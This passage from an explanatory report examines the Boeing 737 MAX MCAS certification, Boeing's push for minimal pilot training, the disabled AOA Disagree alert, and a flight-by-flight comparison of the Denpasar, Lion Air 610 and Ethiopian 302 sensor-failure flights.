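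Investigators disagree on how much of this testing took place. KNKT's report gives Boeing's account but later states that the simulator tests never covered the full 2.5 degrees. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes KNKT's finding that Boeing considered only three seconds of MCAS movement, or 0.81 degrees. NTSB accepts that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the simulator after the redesign. The disagreement matters for judging Boeing's candor but matters less for the safety analysis, because even on Boeing's account the pilots faced a single stabilizer movement that was not triggered by a false sensor reading.

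Boeing's reasoning has a problem even if the low-speed tests took place. Boeing treated high speed and low speed as separate cases and took the worse rating. But in a single flight, MCAS can make a large stabilizer movement at low speed, and the aircraft can then dive and gain speed with the stabilizer still in that position. Neither case covers this, because the high-speed case included only a small movement.

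The hazard assessment also left out repeated commands, which Boeing had dismissed as no worse than a single command. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down. A single three-second runaway would have used less than a fifth of that range, but two uncorrected 2.5-degree commands were enough to reach the end of it.

Boeing studied combinations of sensor failures in a separate analysis of the systems that measure airspeed and altitude. It considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by false readings from the other. Boeing judged that the effects could be very serious until the crew recognized the problem, but that the two failures together were so unlikely that the design met the standard. This reasoning was adequate for the displays, but a false reading from just one sensor could cause MCAS to start moving the stabilizer. The stabilizer analysis did not trace that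 reading back to the sensor. A review that connected the two analyses would have had to consider the alarms and the nose-down commands together.

KNKT found that Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment after redesigning MCAS but did not update the stabilizer's safety document, which still described the earlier, weaker version. An FAA specialist who relied on that document would have been assessing an outdated design.

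### The defence of accepted practice

Boeing can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that it used an accepted method. It told the NTSB that it makes the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and the NTSB agreed that these assumptions were consistent with federal requirements and FAA guidance. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed the approval of MCAS. In a draft report, they identified gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

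The committee's staff replied that a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months, which they called "clear evidence that the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed". Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the crashes, although even a sound standard allows for some accidents. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours when the first aircraft crashed. At one loss per billion hours, the expected number of losses from this cause by then would have been 0.0005.

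The defence answers the charge that Boeing invented a convenient assumption for the MAX better than it shows that the company did everything the guidance asked. The FAA lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly, but one condition is that the manufacturer show that its warnings and controls minimize crew error. The rules also call for an analysis of the warnings a crew will receive and the action it must take. Boeing's tests left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off, so the company could not convincingly meet these requirements for that failure.

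Boeing also had better information than the FAA's guidance, because the November 2012 test concerned MCAS itself. The guidance's three-second figure was a general one for use across many aircraft. Boeing kept the three-second figure, and the FAA accepted an analysis that relied on it.

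## What airlines and pilots were taught and told

Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognize a false MCAS command and counter it with trim within seconds. Training could have made that response more likely, but pilots moving to the MAX from the older 737 NG needed only a computer-based course, which the FAA estimated would take about two hours. Neither the course nor the crew manual explained MCAS. Boeing had wanted a short course since at least 2011, before its engineers had decided what MCAS would do.

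### Why Boeing wanted Level B

A pilot qualified on one version of an aircraft needs differences training to fly another, and the FAA grades that training from A to E. At Level A, pilots read printed material on their own. Level B adds aids such as slides, videos and computer lessons. Levels C and D require increasingly realistic training devices, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The step from B to C matters most to an airline, because a pilot can take a Level B course on a laptop, while higher levels require special equipment and more time away from flying.

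Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B differences training "was a design objective". In May 2013 he emailed senior engineers that the training had to stay at Level B and within 16 hours. He listed an autopilot change that resulted from adding MCAS among the threats to this goal. A few weeks later, Boeing employees met to decide how to describe MCAS, and noted in their minutes that calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They chose to present it as an addition to the Speed Trim System, partly so that the FAA would ask for less. The description was accurate, and one of Boeing's authorized representatives agreed to it.

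The training goal also affected what Boeing put in the cockpit. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed so that crews can check the measured speed against it. Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can make the airspeed displays disagree, and the indicator might have helped a crew in that situation.

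Boeing was meanwhile selling the MAX as if the FAA had already agreed to its training plans. In slides prepared for Ethiopian Airlines in March 2014, it listed Level B as the highest level of pilot training required, with a small note that this was pending certification. In a press release that July, it left out the note and stated that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not make its provisional decision on training until August 2016.

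The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which decides how much training pilots need, wrote in May 2015 that it disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator. It named six new systems that might require more training and thought that at least one of them would need a full flight simulator. MCAS was not among the six. The group accepted Level B training after flight tests, and the FAA believed that Boeing had resolved the concerns. The group was willing to challenge Boeing over systems it thought were significant, but Boeing had given it little reason to include MCAS.

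### What a simulator requirement would have cost

In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US airline to fly the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if, for any reason, the airline's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours.

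Southwest had 34 MAX aircraft when the FAA grounded the fleet, and by October 2019 it had firm orders for another 246 and options on 115 more. At $1 million per aircraft, Boeing's exposure was $280 million on the delivered aircraft and firm orders, and $395 million if Southwest used every option. The higher figure is evidently the source of the "up to $400 million" that CBS News reported.

These totals assume that a simulator requirement would have triggered the $1 million payment. The committee interpreted the contract this way in its summary, which AirInsight quotes, and put the discount at "at least $1 million" per aircraft. The terms Southwest described to the committee are less clear, since pilots could presumably have flown both versions after completing a simulator session. But Boeing would have had to pay for much of the training either way.

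Requiring simulator training would also have caused delays. If a simulator session lasts three hours and trains two pilots, a simulator running six sessions a day can train 12 pilots a day. In January 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators and nearly 10,000 pilots, so training them all at that rate would have taken about nine months. American Airlines had one simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots and would have needed almost a year. In practice, training would have taken longer because airlines also use simulators for routine training.

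Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, said they knew little about the Southwest contract. This is plausible, but it doesn't much weaken the case that money influenced the design, because the engineers and technical pilots had Level B as a ground rule and could follow it without knowing what failing to achieve it would cost Boeing. Leverkuhn acknowledged that without Level B, Boeing would have had to compensate airlines in some way.

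### How MCAS disappeared from the manual

Boeing told Southwest about MCAS in July 2014, when Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who later became the 737's chief technical pilot, helped give the airline a 75-page presentation on training. Two slides described MCAS as a function that operated near a stall, not in normal flight, and moved the trim wheel slightly. This was the weaker version of MCAS that existed at the time. Southwest's pilots never received the information. The pilots' unions at Southwest and American Airlines both say their members learned of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash.

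On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the Flight Crew Operations Manual, the book that explains an aircraft's systems and procedures to its pilots. His email described MCAS as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and said it operated far outside normal flying. This was roughly true when the sensors were right, but not when MCAS received a false reading.

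The FAA agreed to the deletion. The officials who approved it did not know about the redesign, and neither did the Aircraft Evaluation Group when it settled on Level B that August. Both learned of it only after Lion Air 610 crashed.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish that anyone coordinated the two events, despite their suspicious timing. It found no evidence that Forkner knew of the redesign when he wrote to the FAA. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request, and Teal could not recall whether he had. Both thought somebody should have told Forkner about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had. If nobody did, Boeing's organization had separated the people who changed MCAS from the people who described it to the FAA.

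Forkner seems to have learned more by November 2016. In messages from that month, which became public in 2019, he told a colleague that MCAS was active at low speed in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyer said that the simulator was not working properly, and a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. The FAA certified the MAX about four months after the messages, and MCAS stayed out of the manual.

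### The argument for leaving it out

Boeing held that crews did not need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer. This argument has some merit, because the procedure does not depend on why the stabilizer is moving. A crew that sees unwanted trim can cut power to the trim motor whether the cause is a stuck switch, a short circuit or software. A manual that explained every function that might fail would also be too long to remember.

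But a single remedy helps only if pilots recognize when to use it, and a false MCAS activation did not look like the runaway they had practised. In its requirements document for MCAS, Boeing rated a stabilizer runaway in a wind-up turn as hazardous rather than catastrophic, on the condition of "pilot training to recognize the runaway" and teamwork. Boeing may have meant the standard runaway training that 737 pilots already received. If so, it was relying on pilots to recognize an unfamiliar failure from practice with a different one.

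Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots needed an accurate mental model of new automation, including its limits and how to recover when it fails. She thought they should have experienced an MCAS failure in simulation. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, similarly argued that pilots should first face such emergencies in a simulator, not with passengers on board. These objections apply to any automated function that can move a flight control on its own, and don't depend on hindsight about the two accident crews.

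Leverkuhn and Teal defended Level B as a safety measure. Leverkuhn argued that a pilot who flew an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit should not have to keep remembering which aircraft it was. That is a good reason to make the two versions handle alike, but a weak one for withholding information, because a pilot can know that MCAS exists without flying any differently on a normal day. Teal added that a demand for more training would have meant that Boeing had failed to make a safe airplane. Under a program leader with that view, an employee who asked for more training was in effect criticizing the design.

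Some employees also had doubts about pilots' skills. In July 2014, while working on checklists, Forkner suggested presenting a trim technique to the FAA as a very intuitive basic skill, because this carried the least risk to Level B. A colleague replied that he feared the skill was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied heavily on automation. Forkner answered that this was "probably true" but that the Level B requirement left them little choice. The exchange, which was not about MCAS, shows that Boeing's technical pilots could doubt an assumption about pilots' trimming skills and still rely on it to protect the training goal.

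### Airlines that asked about simulators

The FAA's decision set a minimum for pilot training. Airlines could add more, and foreign regulators could require it, so after August 2016 Boeing still had to persuade its customers that the minimum was enough.

In March 2017 a Boeing sales director passed on an airline's question about the cost of training its crews. Forkner replied that there would be no simulator requirement for pilots moving from the NG. "Boeing will not allow that to happen," he wrote, and promised to confront any regulator who tried. In June he wrote to an airline that was considering a three-hour simulator session and told it that a simulator requirement would burden its operation. He also said that once the engines were running, the only procedural difference between the two aircraft was that the MAX's landing-gear handle had no "off" position.

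That airline's name is redacted in the published emails. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes an instant message from 5 June 2017 in which Forkner named Lion Air as a customer that might need a simulator to fly the MAX. He blamed this on the airline's "own stupidity" and said he was scrambling to undo it. The committee found that he talked one unnamed customer out of a simulator requirement. In December he boasted of making another foreign airline feel stupid for wanting extra training, and claimed his efforts saved Boeing a "sick amount" of money.

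Forkner's language was contemptuous, but he was pursuing an objective that Leverkuhn and Teal's program had set and his own division had rewarded. In December 2014 he wrote that he would be blamed if Boeing lost Level B. In September 2016, a month after the FAA's provisional approval, Boeing gave his team an award for developing the Level B course. Leverkuhn and Teal, who did not supervise him, said they had no idea he was pressing airlines in this way.

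### What the airlines could have chosen

Airlines were partly responsible for this policy. Southwest had negotiated terms that penalized Boeing if pilots needed extra training, and Boeing promoted Level B because its customers wanted lower costs, as some apparently still did after the first crash. According to HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max*, Boeing gave in to the carriers by proposing the lowest level of training on MCAS, and the FAA replied on 1 March 2019 that this "may not meet" its requirements.

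An airline could have insisted on a simulator session, as at least one considered doing, or given crews more practice with a runaway stabilizer in the NG simulators it already had. Either would probably have helped a little, because crews would have rehearsed reaching for the cutout switches. But an instructor who had never heard of MCAS could not have designed an exercise around repeated nose-down commands, or warned pilots that releasing the trim switch would start the next one.

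MAX simulators were scarce and imperfect, so even an airline willing to pay for a session could not be sure it would prepare pilots well. TRU Simulation + Training, which built the simulators for Boeing, announced its first delivery in November 2017, a month after Southwest began flying the aircraft. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 reported discrepancies in a simulator near London's Gatwick airport. Another employee asked a colleague whether he would put his family on an aircraft flown by pilots trained in a MAX simulator, and the colleague said no.

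Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines had to decide on training with this information. Boeing had told Ethiopian in its slides to expect Level B, and the FAA had confirmed it. Lion Air seems to have at least considered doing more. One can reasonably ask both airlines how well their crews handled the emergencies they knew about, but not why they failed to train for a function Boeing had removed from the manual.

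Southwest is a harder case because some of its staff had seen MCAS on a slide. With hindsight, they should have asked what would happen if MCAS acted on bad data. But Boeing had told them that it made small movements in rare conditions, and nobody at Southwest had been told about the redesign, so the airline had no obvious reason to act on the little it knew.

### The AOA Disagree alert

Boeing also gave airlines wrong information about a cockpit warning that could have pointed crews to a faulty sensor. The AOA Disagree message appears when the two angle-of-attack (AOA) readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing made it standard on the 737 NG in 2006, after a customer asked for it, and carried it over to the MAX. A separate dial, the AOA indicator, displays the angle itself. It was optional, and fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion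 Air crash had one.

The alert stopped working on aircraft without the optional dial because of a software repair. Early in 2014, Boeing's requirements linked the alert to the dial. Its supplier, Rockwell Collins, asked about this. In November Boeing said that the two should be separate, and Collins delivered software that separated them. In May 2015, Boeing reported that the alert could appear even when a sensor was sending no valid data. Collins fixed this in July by making the software check that the dial was on display before showing the alert, so the alert could no longer appear on aircraft without the dial. Boeing tested the repair, saw that the reported problem was gone, and accepted it.

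Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, so Boeing postponed the repair until a software update planned for 2020. An authorized representative agreed, and nobody told the FAA. In October an employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin telling them what they might be missing. A colleague preferred a Fleet Team Digest, a notice Boeing sends airlines about issues with aircraft in service. Boeing drafted the digest but never sent it.

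Collins had reason to expect that airlines would hear about the fault, because the problem report Boeing sent it in August 2017 included a line about informing operators through a digest. After the second crash, Boeing publicly attributed the fault to its supplier's software but did not mention that its own employees had tested and accepted the change.

About 250 MAX aircraft were in service by November 2018, and roughly 200 of them lacked a working alert. Boeing's manuals still described it, and the one Boeing gave Lion Air in August 2018, a year after the discovery, included a picture of the alert and explained when it would appear. This was arguably worse than leaving the alert out of the manual, since a pilot who trusted the manual could take a blank display as evidence that the sensors agreed. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the dial, and neither could have known that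 the alert would not work without it.

Boeing and the FAA both said the alert was not critical to safety, and Boeing pointed out that it did not require any specific action from pilots. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, accepted this but wrote that the alert still had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. John Hamilton, Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft, testified that he was not sure why the company had not notified its customers.

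The alert alone probably would not have saved either flight. Pilots who did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor had no reason to connect a message about angle of attack with a stabilizer that kept moving. The alert could have been more useful on the ground, where mechanics could have used it to decide what to test. The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, a mechanic fitted a replacement sensor that was off by 21 degrees, more than twice the difference needed to trigger the alert.

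## Three flights with the same fault

With that replacement sensor, the Lion Air aircraft reached Jakarta safely on the night of 28 October 2018 but crashed the next morning. Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019 after one of its sensors failed. These are the only known flights on which airline pilots faced MCAS acting on false data, so arguments about whether pilots could control it depend heavily on them.

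### A fault the aircraft could not detect

The Lion Air aircraft's trouble began on 26 October, when warning flags started to replace the speed and altitude on the captain's display. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), Ethiopia's official report on the later crash, explains what triggers such flags. A computer checks the electrical signal from each angle-of-attack sensor, which has a small vane that turns with the airflow. If the voltage is zero, the signal's strength is out of range, or the calculated angle is beyond the vane's mechanical stops, the computer rejects the signal and the flags appear. The original Lion Air sensor was therefore probably failing in a way the aircraft could detect.

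Mechanics in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October with a used one that Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Miramar, Florida, had worked on in 2017. Xtra had miscalibrated it, which caused the 21-degree error. Indonesian investigators traced the likely mistake to a test device that differed from the one in the sensor's maintenance manual. The device could measure the vane's position from either a true zero or a zero the technician chose. If a technician left it on the wrong setting, both of the sensor's internal measuring elements could end up with the same error while the test result looked normal. Xtra had no written instructions for using the device. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate in October 2019.

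A miscalibrated sensor can pass all three checks, so the mechanics did not know they had replaced a sensor that blanked the captain's displays with one that made them show plausible but false numbers.

A test after installation should have caught this. The usual method needs a special fixture, but a mechanic without one can move the vane by hand to its highest, middle and lowest positions and read the angles from an onboard computer. The engineer in Denpasar said he had done this, but he recorded no readings. He also gave investigators photographs of the test, but they found that the photographs did not show the accident aircraft. The investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the sensor properly.

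### Denpasar to Jakarta

The captain of the night flight knew that mechanics had changed the sensor. A third pilot, qualified on the 737 and travelling as a passenger, sat in the cockpit's spare seat. The aircraft took off at about 22:20 local time. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and a message soon warned that the two airspeed readings disagreed. The captain compared both displays with the standby instrument, decided that his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer.

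After the flaps came up, the captain noticed that the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down whenever the first officer stopped trimming. After the third time, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. He later restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again. About 12 minutes after take-off, he told controllers that the crew had resolved the problem and would continue to Jakarta. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, with the stick shaker still running, and landed about an hour and a half after take-off.

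Nobody has fully settled what the third pilot contributed. Press reports in March 2019 said that he recognized the trim problem and told the crew to cut the power. KNKT's *Preliminary Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) did not mention him, and credited the captain with noticing the automatic trim and moving the switches. Both accounts could be true, since the third pilot may have suggested what the captain then did. Even if he only watched and read checklists, the third pilot had an advantage over his colleagues, because he could watch the trim wheel without also having to fly the aircraft or talk to controllers.

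This crew knew nothing about MCAS, but by the time they landed, the captain knew that something was trimming the nose down, that the trim switch stopped it for a few seconds, and that the cutout switches stopped it for good. In the maintenance log, he wrote only that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a light had warned of a pressure difference in the system that gives the column its feel. He left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. In a separate electronic report to the airline, he wrote that the Speed Trim System had run in the wrong direction. This was a good description of what he had seen, but the mechanics worked from the log.

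Mechanics in Jakarta flushed the air data units, cleaned an electrical connector, found nothing wrong in ground tests, and released the aircraft. KNKT found that the incomplete log entry left the real fault uncorrected. It also meant that the next crew got no warning and didn't learn how the captain had controlled MCAS, although they had the same switches.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off again at 06:20. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. This captain, whose displays had the false readings, kept control himself while the first officer asked controllers what altitude their radar showed.

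When the crew raised the flaps about two minutes later, MCAS pushed the nose down for around 10 seconds. They extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS, though nothing suggests they knew why. At about 06:25 they raised the flaps a second time and the nose-down commands resumed. For nearly six minutes the captain trimmed the nose back up after each command, more than 20 times, and held the aircraft at around 5,000 feet.

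He was doing almost exactly what Boeing's safety analysis had assumed a pilot would do. It worked for as long as he kept doing it, but it could not end the problem. It may have hidden the danger from him, since the stabilizer kept responding to his switch. Meanwhile, the first officer was having trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

Just before 06:31 the captain asked the first officer to take control and turned to the radio. He does not seem to have mentioned how much trimming he had been doing. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, which left part of each MCAS command in place, and the stabilizer moved steadily nose-down. In less than a minute the aircraft was in a dive. The recorders stopped just before 06:32, between 11 and 12 minutes after take-off. Many accounts say 13 minutes, probably because they count to the time when controllers lost contact.

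An ordinary handover between the two pilots was enough to lose the aircraft. The captain had about 6,000 flying hours and the first officer more than 5,000, most of them on the 737, so inexperience does not explain this accident well. Both were probably below their best, since the captain said he had flu and the airline had called the first officer in early that morning.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

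The Ethiopian pilots differed more in experience. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours. EAIB reconstructed the flight from the two recorders. The times below are local.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading starts to diverge and soon reaches 74.5 degrees, while the right one peaks at 15.3. The left stick shaker starts. |
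| 08:38:56 to 08:39:01 | The captain twice tries and fails to engage the autopilot. |
| 08:39:23 | The autopilot engages on the third attempt. |
| 08:39:45 | The captain orders the flaps up. |
| 08:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects. |
| 08:40:00 | MCAS acts for nine seconds and moves the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. |
| 08:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds, to 2.3 units. |
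| 08:40:22 | MCAS acts again. |
| 08:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds, which interrupts MCAS. |
| 08:40:38 | The crew use the cutout switches, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units. |
| 08:40:43 | MCAS issues a third command, but the stabilizer does not move. |
| 08:41:21 | The speed passes 340 knots, the aircraft's limit, and a warning sounds until the end. |
| 08:41:49 | The first officer tries to turn the trim wheel by hand and within seconds reports that it is not working. |
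| 08:43:11 | The recorder shows two short nose-up trim inputs, so the power is on again. |
| 08:43:21 | MCAS acts for about five seconds and moves the stabilizer to 1 unit. |
| 08:43:44 | The recordings end, with the nose more than 40 degrees down. |

One trim unit is about one degree of stabilizer movement, so the first MCAS command used its full 2.5 degrees. The first officer suggested the cutout switches 35 seconds after that command began, which was a good diagnosis given his experience.

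By then the sensor's false readings had affected several other systems. They corrupted the captain's speed and altitude displays. They also produced a false minimum speed, higher than the aircraft was flying, so the autopilot lowered the nose to go faster. The automatic throttle lost valid commands and left the engines near take-off power. The only sign of this was the word "ARM" on a display where the pilots would normally have seen "N1". For most of the flight the engines stayed at about 94 percent on the gauge that pilots use to set thrust.

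Investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, which helped the Ethiopians read the recorders, says that tests by the sensor's manufacturer left only one explanation, that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the vane and broken its heater wires. EAIB says that the heater lost power, and lists electrical and flight-control faults from the aircraft's previous three months, which a bird strike cannot explain.

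A bird strike is the more convincing explanation. According to EAIB's own description, the heater warning comes on three to five seconds after the current drops. It came on at 08:38:48, so the heater probably failed between 08:38:43 and 08:38:45, just as the reading began to go wrong. A single impact explains both the heater failure and the bad reading. A power failure explains the heater failure but not why a vane in warm, low-altitude air would swing through 60 degrees.

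### Why the trim wheel would not turn

After the crew cut power to the electric trim, they could trim only by turning a wheel beside their seats that moves the stabilizer through cables and a long screw. The stabilizer was holding the nose down, so the pilots pulled the column to raise the elevator behind it. The air forces on the two surfaces then opposed each other, which loaded the screw and made the wheel hard to turn. The further the aircraft is out of trim, the harder the pilots must pull and the stiffer the wheel becomes.

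Higher speed makes the wheel harder to turn. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a forum post that reproduces part of the Ethiopian investigators' interim report, gives the results of simulator tests that graded how far pilots could turn it. With the stabilizer about as far out of position as on the accident flight, the wheel was "barely movable" even at 220 knots, and the pilots could not complete one turn. During the first officer's attempt on the accident flight, the accurate display showed between 360 and 375 knots. Air loads rise roughly with the square of speed, so they would have been about 2.7 to 2.9 times as great as at 220 knots.

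AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* reports that a US airline crew met the same difficulty in a simulator. In the old technique the title refers to, pilots briefly stop pulling, let the nose drop, turn the wheel while the load is low, and then pull up again. The aircraft loses height during this, and the Ethiopian aircraft was only 1,500 feet above the airfield when the crew cut the power. AVweb adds that Boeing had not indicated that a crew might be unable to move the wheel.

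The captain also needed the first officer's help to pull on the column, which left no one free to turn the wheel. The pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for the roughly two and a half minutes that the power was off. The certification rules allow 75 pounds for a short time. EAIB found that the nose rose when both men pulled and fell when only one did, so the first officer could not let go of the column to do something else without the nose starting to drop.

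This makes the crew's decision to restore the power easier to understand. They had followed the procedure and could not trim, and the electric motor was the remaining way to move the stabilizer. But the next two trim inputs were very short. The earlier nine-second input had moved the stabilizer back by about 1.9 units, judging by how far the second MCAS command must have taken it. At that rate, about 11 more seconds on the switch would have returned it to 4.6 units, if the motor could overcome the load. MCAS could not have acted again until five seconds after the captain let go.

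### What separated the three flights

| | Denpasar to Jakarta | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three | Two | Two |
| Information about MCAS | None | None | A notice from the airline |
| Who flew | First officer, with correct displays | Captain, then first officer | Captain, with false displays |
| Cutout switches | Used, restored, used again | Not used | Used, then restored |
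| Trimming by hand | Worked | Not tried | Failed |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

Knowing that MCAS existed was neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving the fault. The Denpasar crew survived without having heard of it. The Ethiopian 302 crew had been sent a description after the first crash and used the correct switches after two MCAS commands, but their aircraft still crashed. The switches did not guarantee safety because they froze the stabilizer in its current position. The Denpasar crew could then trim by hand, but Ethiopian 302 was left badly out of trim at a speed that made the trim wheel almost useless.

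The Denpasar captain restored power to the stabilizer trim as a test, saw the stabilizer move, and cut the power again with little harm done. The same action was much more dangerous when the Ethiopian captain took it, because the aircraft was already nose-heavy and had no margin for another nose-down command.

Workload probably mattered as much as knowledge. The Ethiopian first officer made 13 radio calls in the three and a half minutes after he first contacted radar. In the same period he raised the flaps, suggested the cutout switches, pulled on the column and tried the trim wheel. The third pilot on the night flight had none of these duties. No one can say whether his presence saved the aircraft, but an airline could not have counted on having a third pilot, because Boeing designed the 737 for two.

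### The argument about the pilots

According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, EAIB's final report gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to false sensor data. The US and French investigators objected that the report largely ignored what the pilots did. The NTSB had sent comments on a draft, and when EAIB left them out of the final report, the NTSB published them itself (NTSB, 2022). It later objected to several of the report's findings (NTSB, 2023).

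In a passage quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB argued that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed a recovery. It was not arguing that MCAS was safe. Its position is compatible with its 2019 criticism of Boeing's assumptions about pilots, because recovery can be possible even when Boeing had no good reason to expect a crew to manage it.

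BEA's comments are more detailed and mostly concern the 76 seconds before MCAS first acted. When the stick shaker started, the crew should have carried out the stall recovery procedure from memory, which includes disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttle. An airspeed disagreement message should then have led them to a checklist that calls for a set pitch and 80 percent thrust. BEA calculated that this message appeared on both displays, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot, and nobody reduced the thrust even after the overspeed warning.

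These criticisms are hard to dismiss, because the procedures had nothing to do with MCAS and Boeing had not concealed them. Lower thrust would have kept the speed down, making the control column lighter and the trim wheel easier to turn. But the two procedures conflict. Under one, the pilot lowers the nose because the aircraft may be stalling, and under the other, the pilot holds it 10 degrees up because the instruments may be wrong. The captain had to choose between them just above the runway, with false data on his own display. The automatic throttle, which would normally have reduced the power, had failed because of the same faulty sensor.

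BEA also faults the captain for not trimming enough. It reports that pilots who tried the scenario in a simulator found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. They presumably knew what they were there to test, so this shows only that the response was possible. It is also unclear whether the captain stopped trimming too soon or the cutout stopped the trim for him, because the recorder registers a pilot's trim command only while the cutout switches are in their normal position. His nine-second input ended at almost the same moment as the crew cut the power, and BEA places the cutout during the input.

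BEA wanted the airline to share the criticism. Ethiopian Airlines had sent pilots the notice about MCAS only through a document system on their tablets, and could not tell whether they had read or understood it. BEA also regretted that EAIB had removed parts of the cockpit transcript that showed the first officer in difficulty. That omission weakens the Ethiopian report. EAIB answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and its technical advisers included the state-owned airline, while Boeing advised the US team.

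The public argument had started earlier. In September 2019 William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* that both crashes were failures of airmanship, the skill and judgement pilots are supposed to bring to any aircraft. He thought competent crews would have controlled the speed, trimmed, and switched the system off. Chesley Sullenberger replied in a letter to the magazine that poor training and inexperience are real problems worldwide, but do not excuse a design he called a "death trap". He had flown the accident scenarios in a simulator, and had told Congress that June that even when he knew what was coming, he could see how the crews ran out of time. Dan Carey, head of the American Airlines pilots' union, told the same hearing that it was presumptuous to claim US-trained pilots would have avoided the accidents.

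The Denpasar flight is Langewiesche's best evidence, since it shows that pilots with no knowledge of MCAS could recover. Lion Air 610 weakens his case more than he acknowledges. Its captain trimmed correctly more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed when another qualified pilot trimmed too little for less than a minute. Much of the criticism of the Ethiopian 302 crew is justified, especially over thrust. But Sullenberger's point holds even if Langewiesche is right about every mistake, because Boeing's design depended on ordinary crews.

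### What three flights can show

Two failures in three attempts are very weak evidence of how a typical crew would have done. Treating the three crews as a random sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 99 percent for the chance that a crew fails. The crews were also not a random sample, since two flights involved the same aircraft and airline, and one had an extra pilot.

The flights do tell us something about the standard that the design had to meet. On the most favorable estimate of how often sensors fail, crews could fail no more than about once in 100 attempts. If that had been their true failure rate, the chance of at least two failures in three would have been

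3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about three in 10,000.

Other crews may have met the same fault, dealt with it, and never reported it. Investigators learned of the Denpasar flight only because the aircraft crashed the next day. But nearly 200 such recoveries would be needed to bring the failure rate down to one in 100. Sensor failures of this kind are far too rare on the 737 for so many hidden cases to be credible in the MAX's short service.

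The three flights cannot show whether most crews would have saved the aircraft, but they make it very unlikely that crews were as reliable as Boeing's design required. The design had to work for pilots such as the Ethiopian first officer, who had been qualified to fly passengers for 37 days.

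## What was corrected after each accident

The Lion Air 610 crash gave Boeing and the FAA their first direct evidence of how MCAS behaved in service when a sensor failed. On 4 November 2018, six days after the crash, Indonesian investigators shared a first analysis of the flight recorder with the FAA. According to the FAA, it contained bad angle-of-attack data and unusual stabilizer movements, which the agency and Boeing judged consistent with repeated MCAS activation. From that week, both organizations knew about the danger. Boeing could change the software, and the FAA could order changes or ground the aircraft. In the little over four months before Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off, they gave pilots new instructions but left the software on every MAX unchanged.

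### Two notices that did not name MCAS

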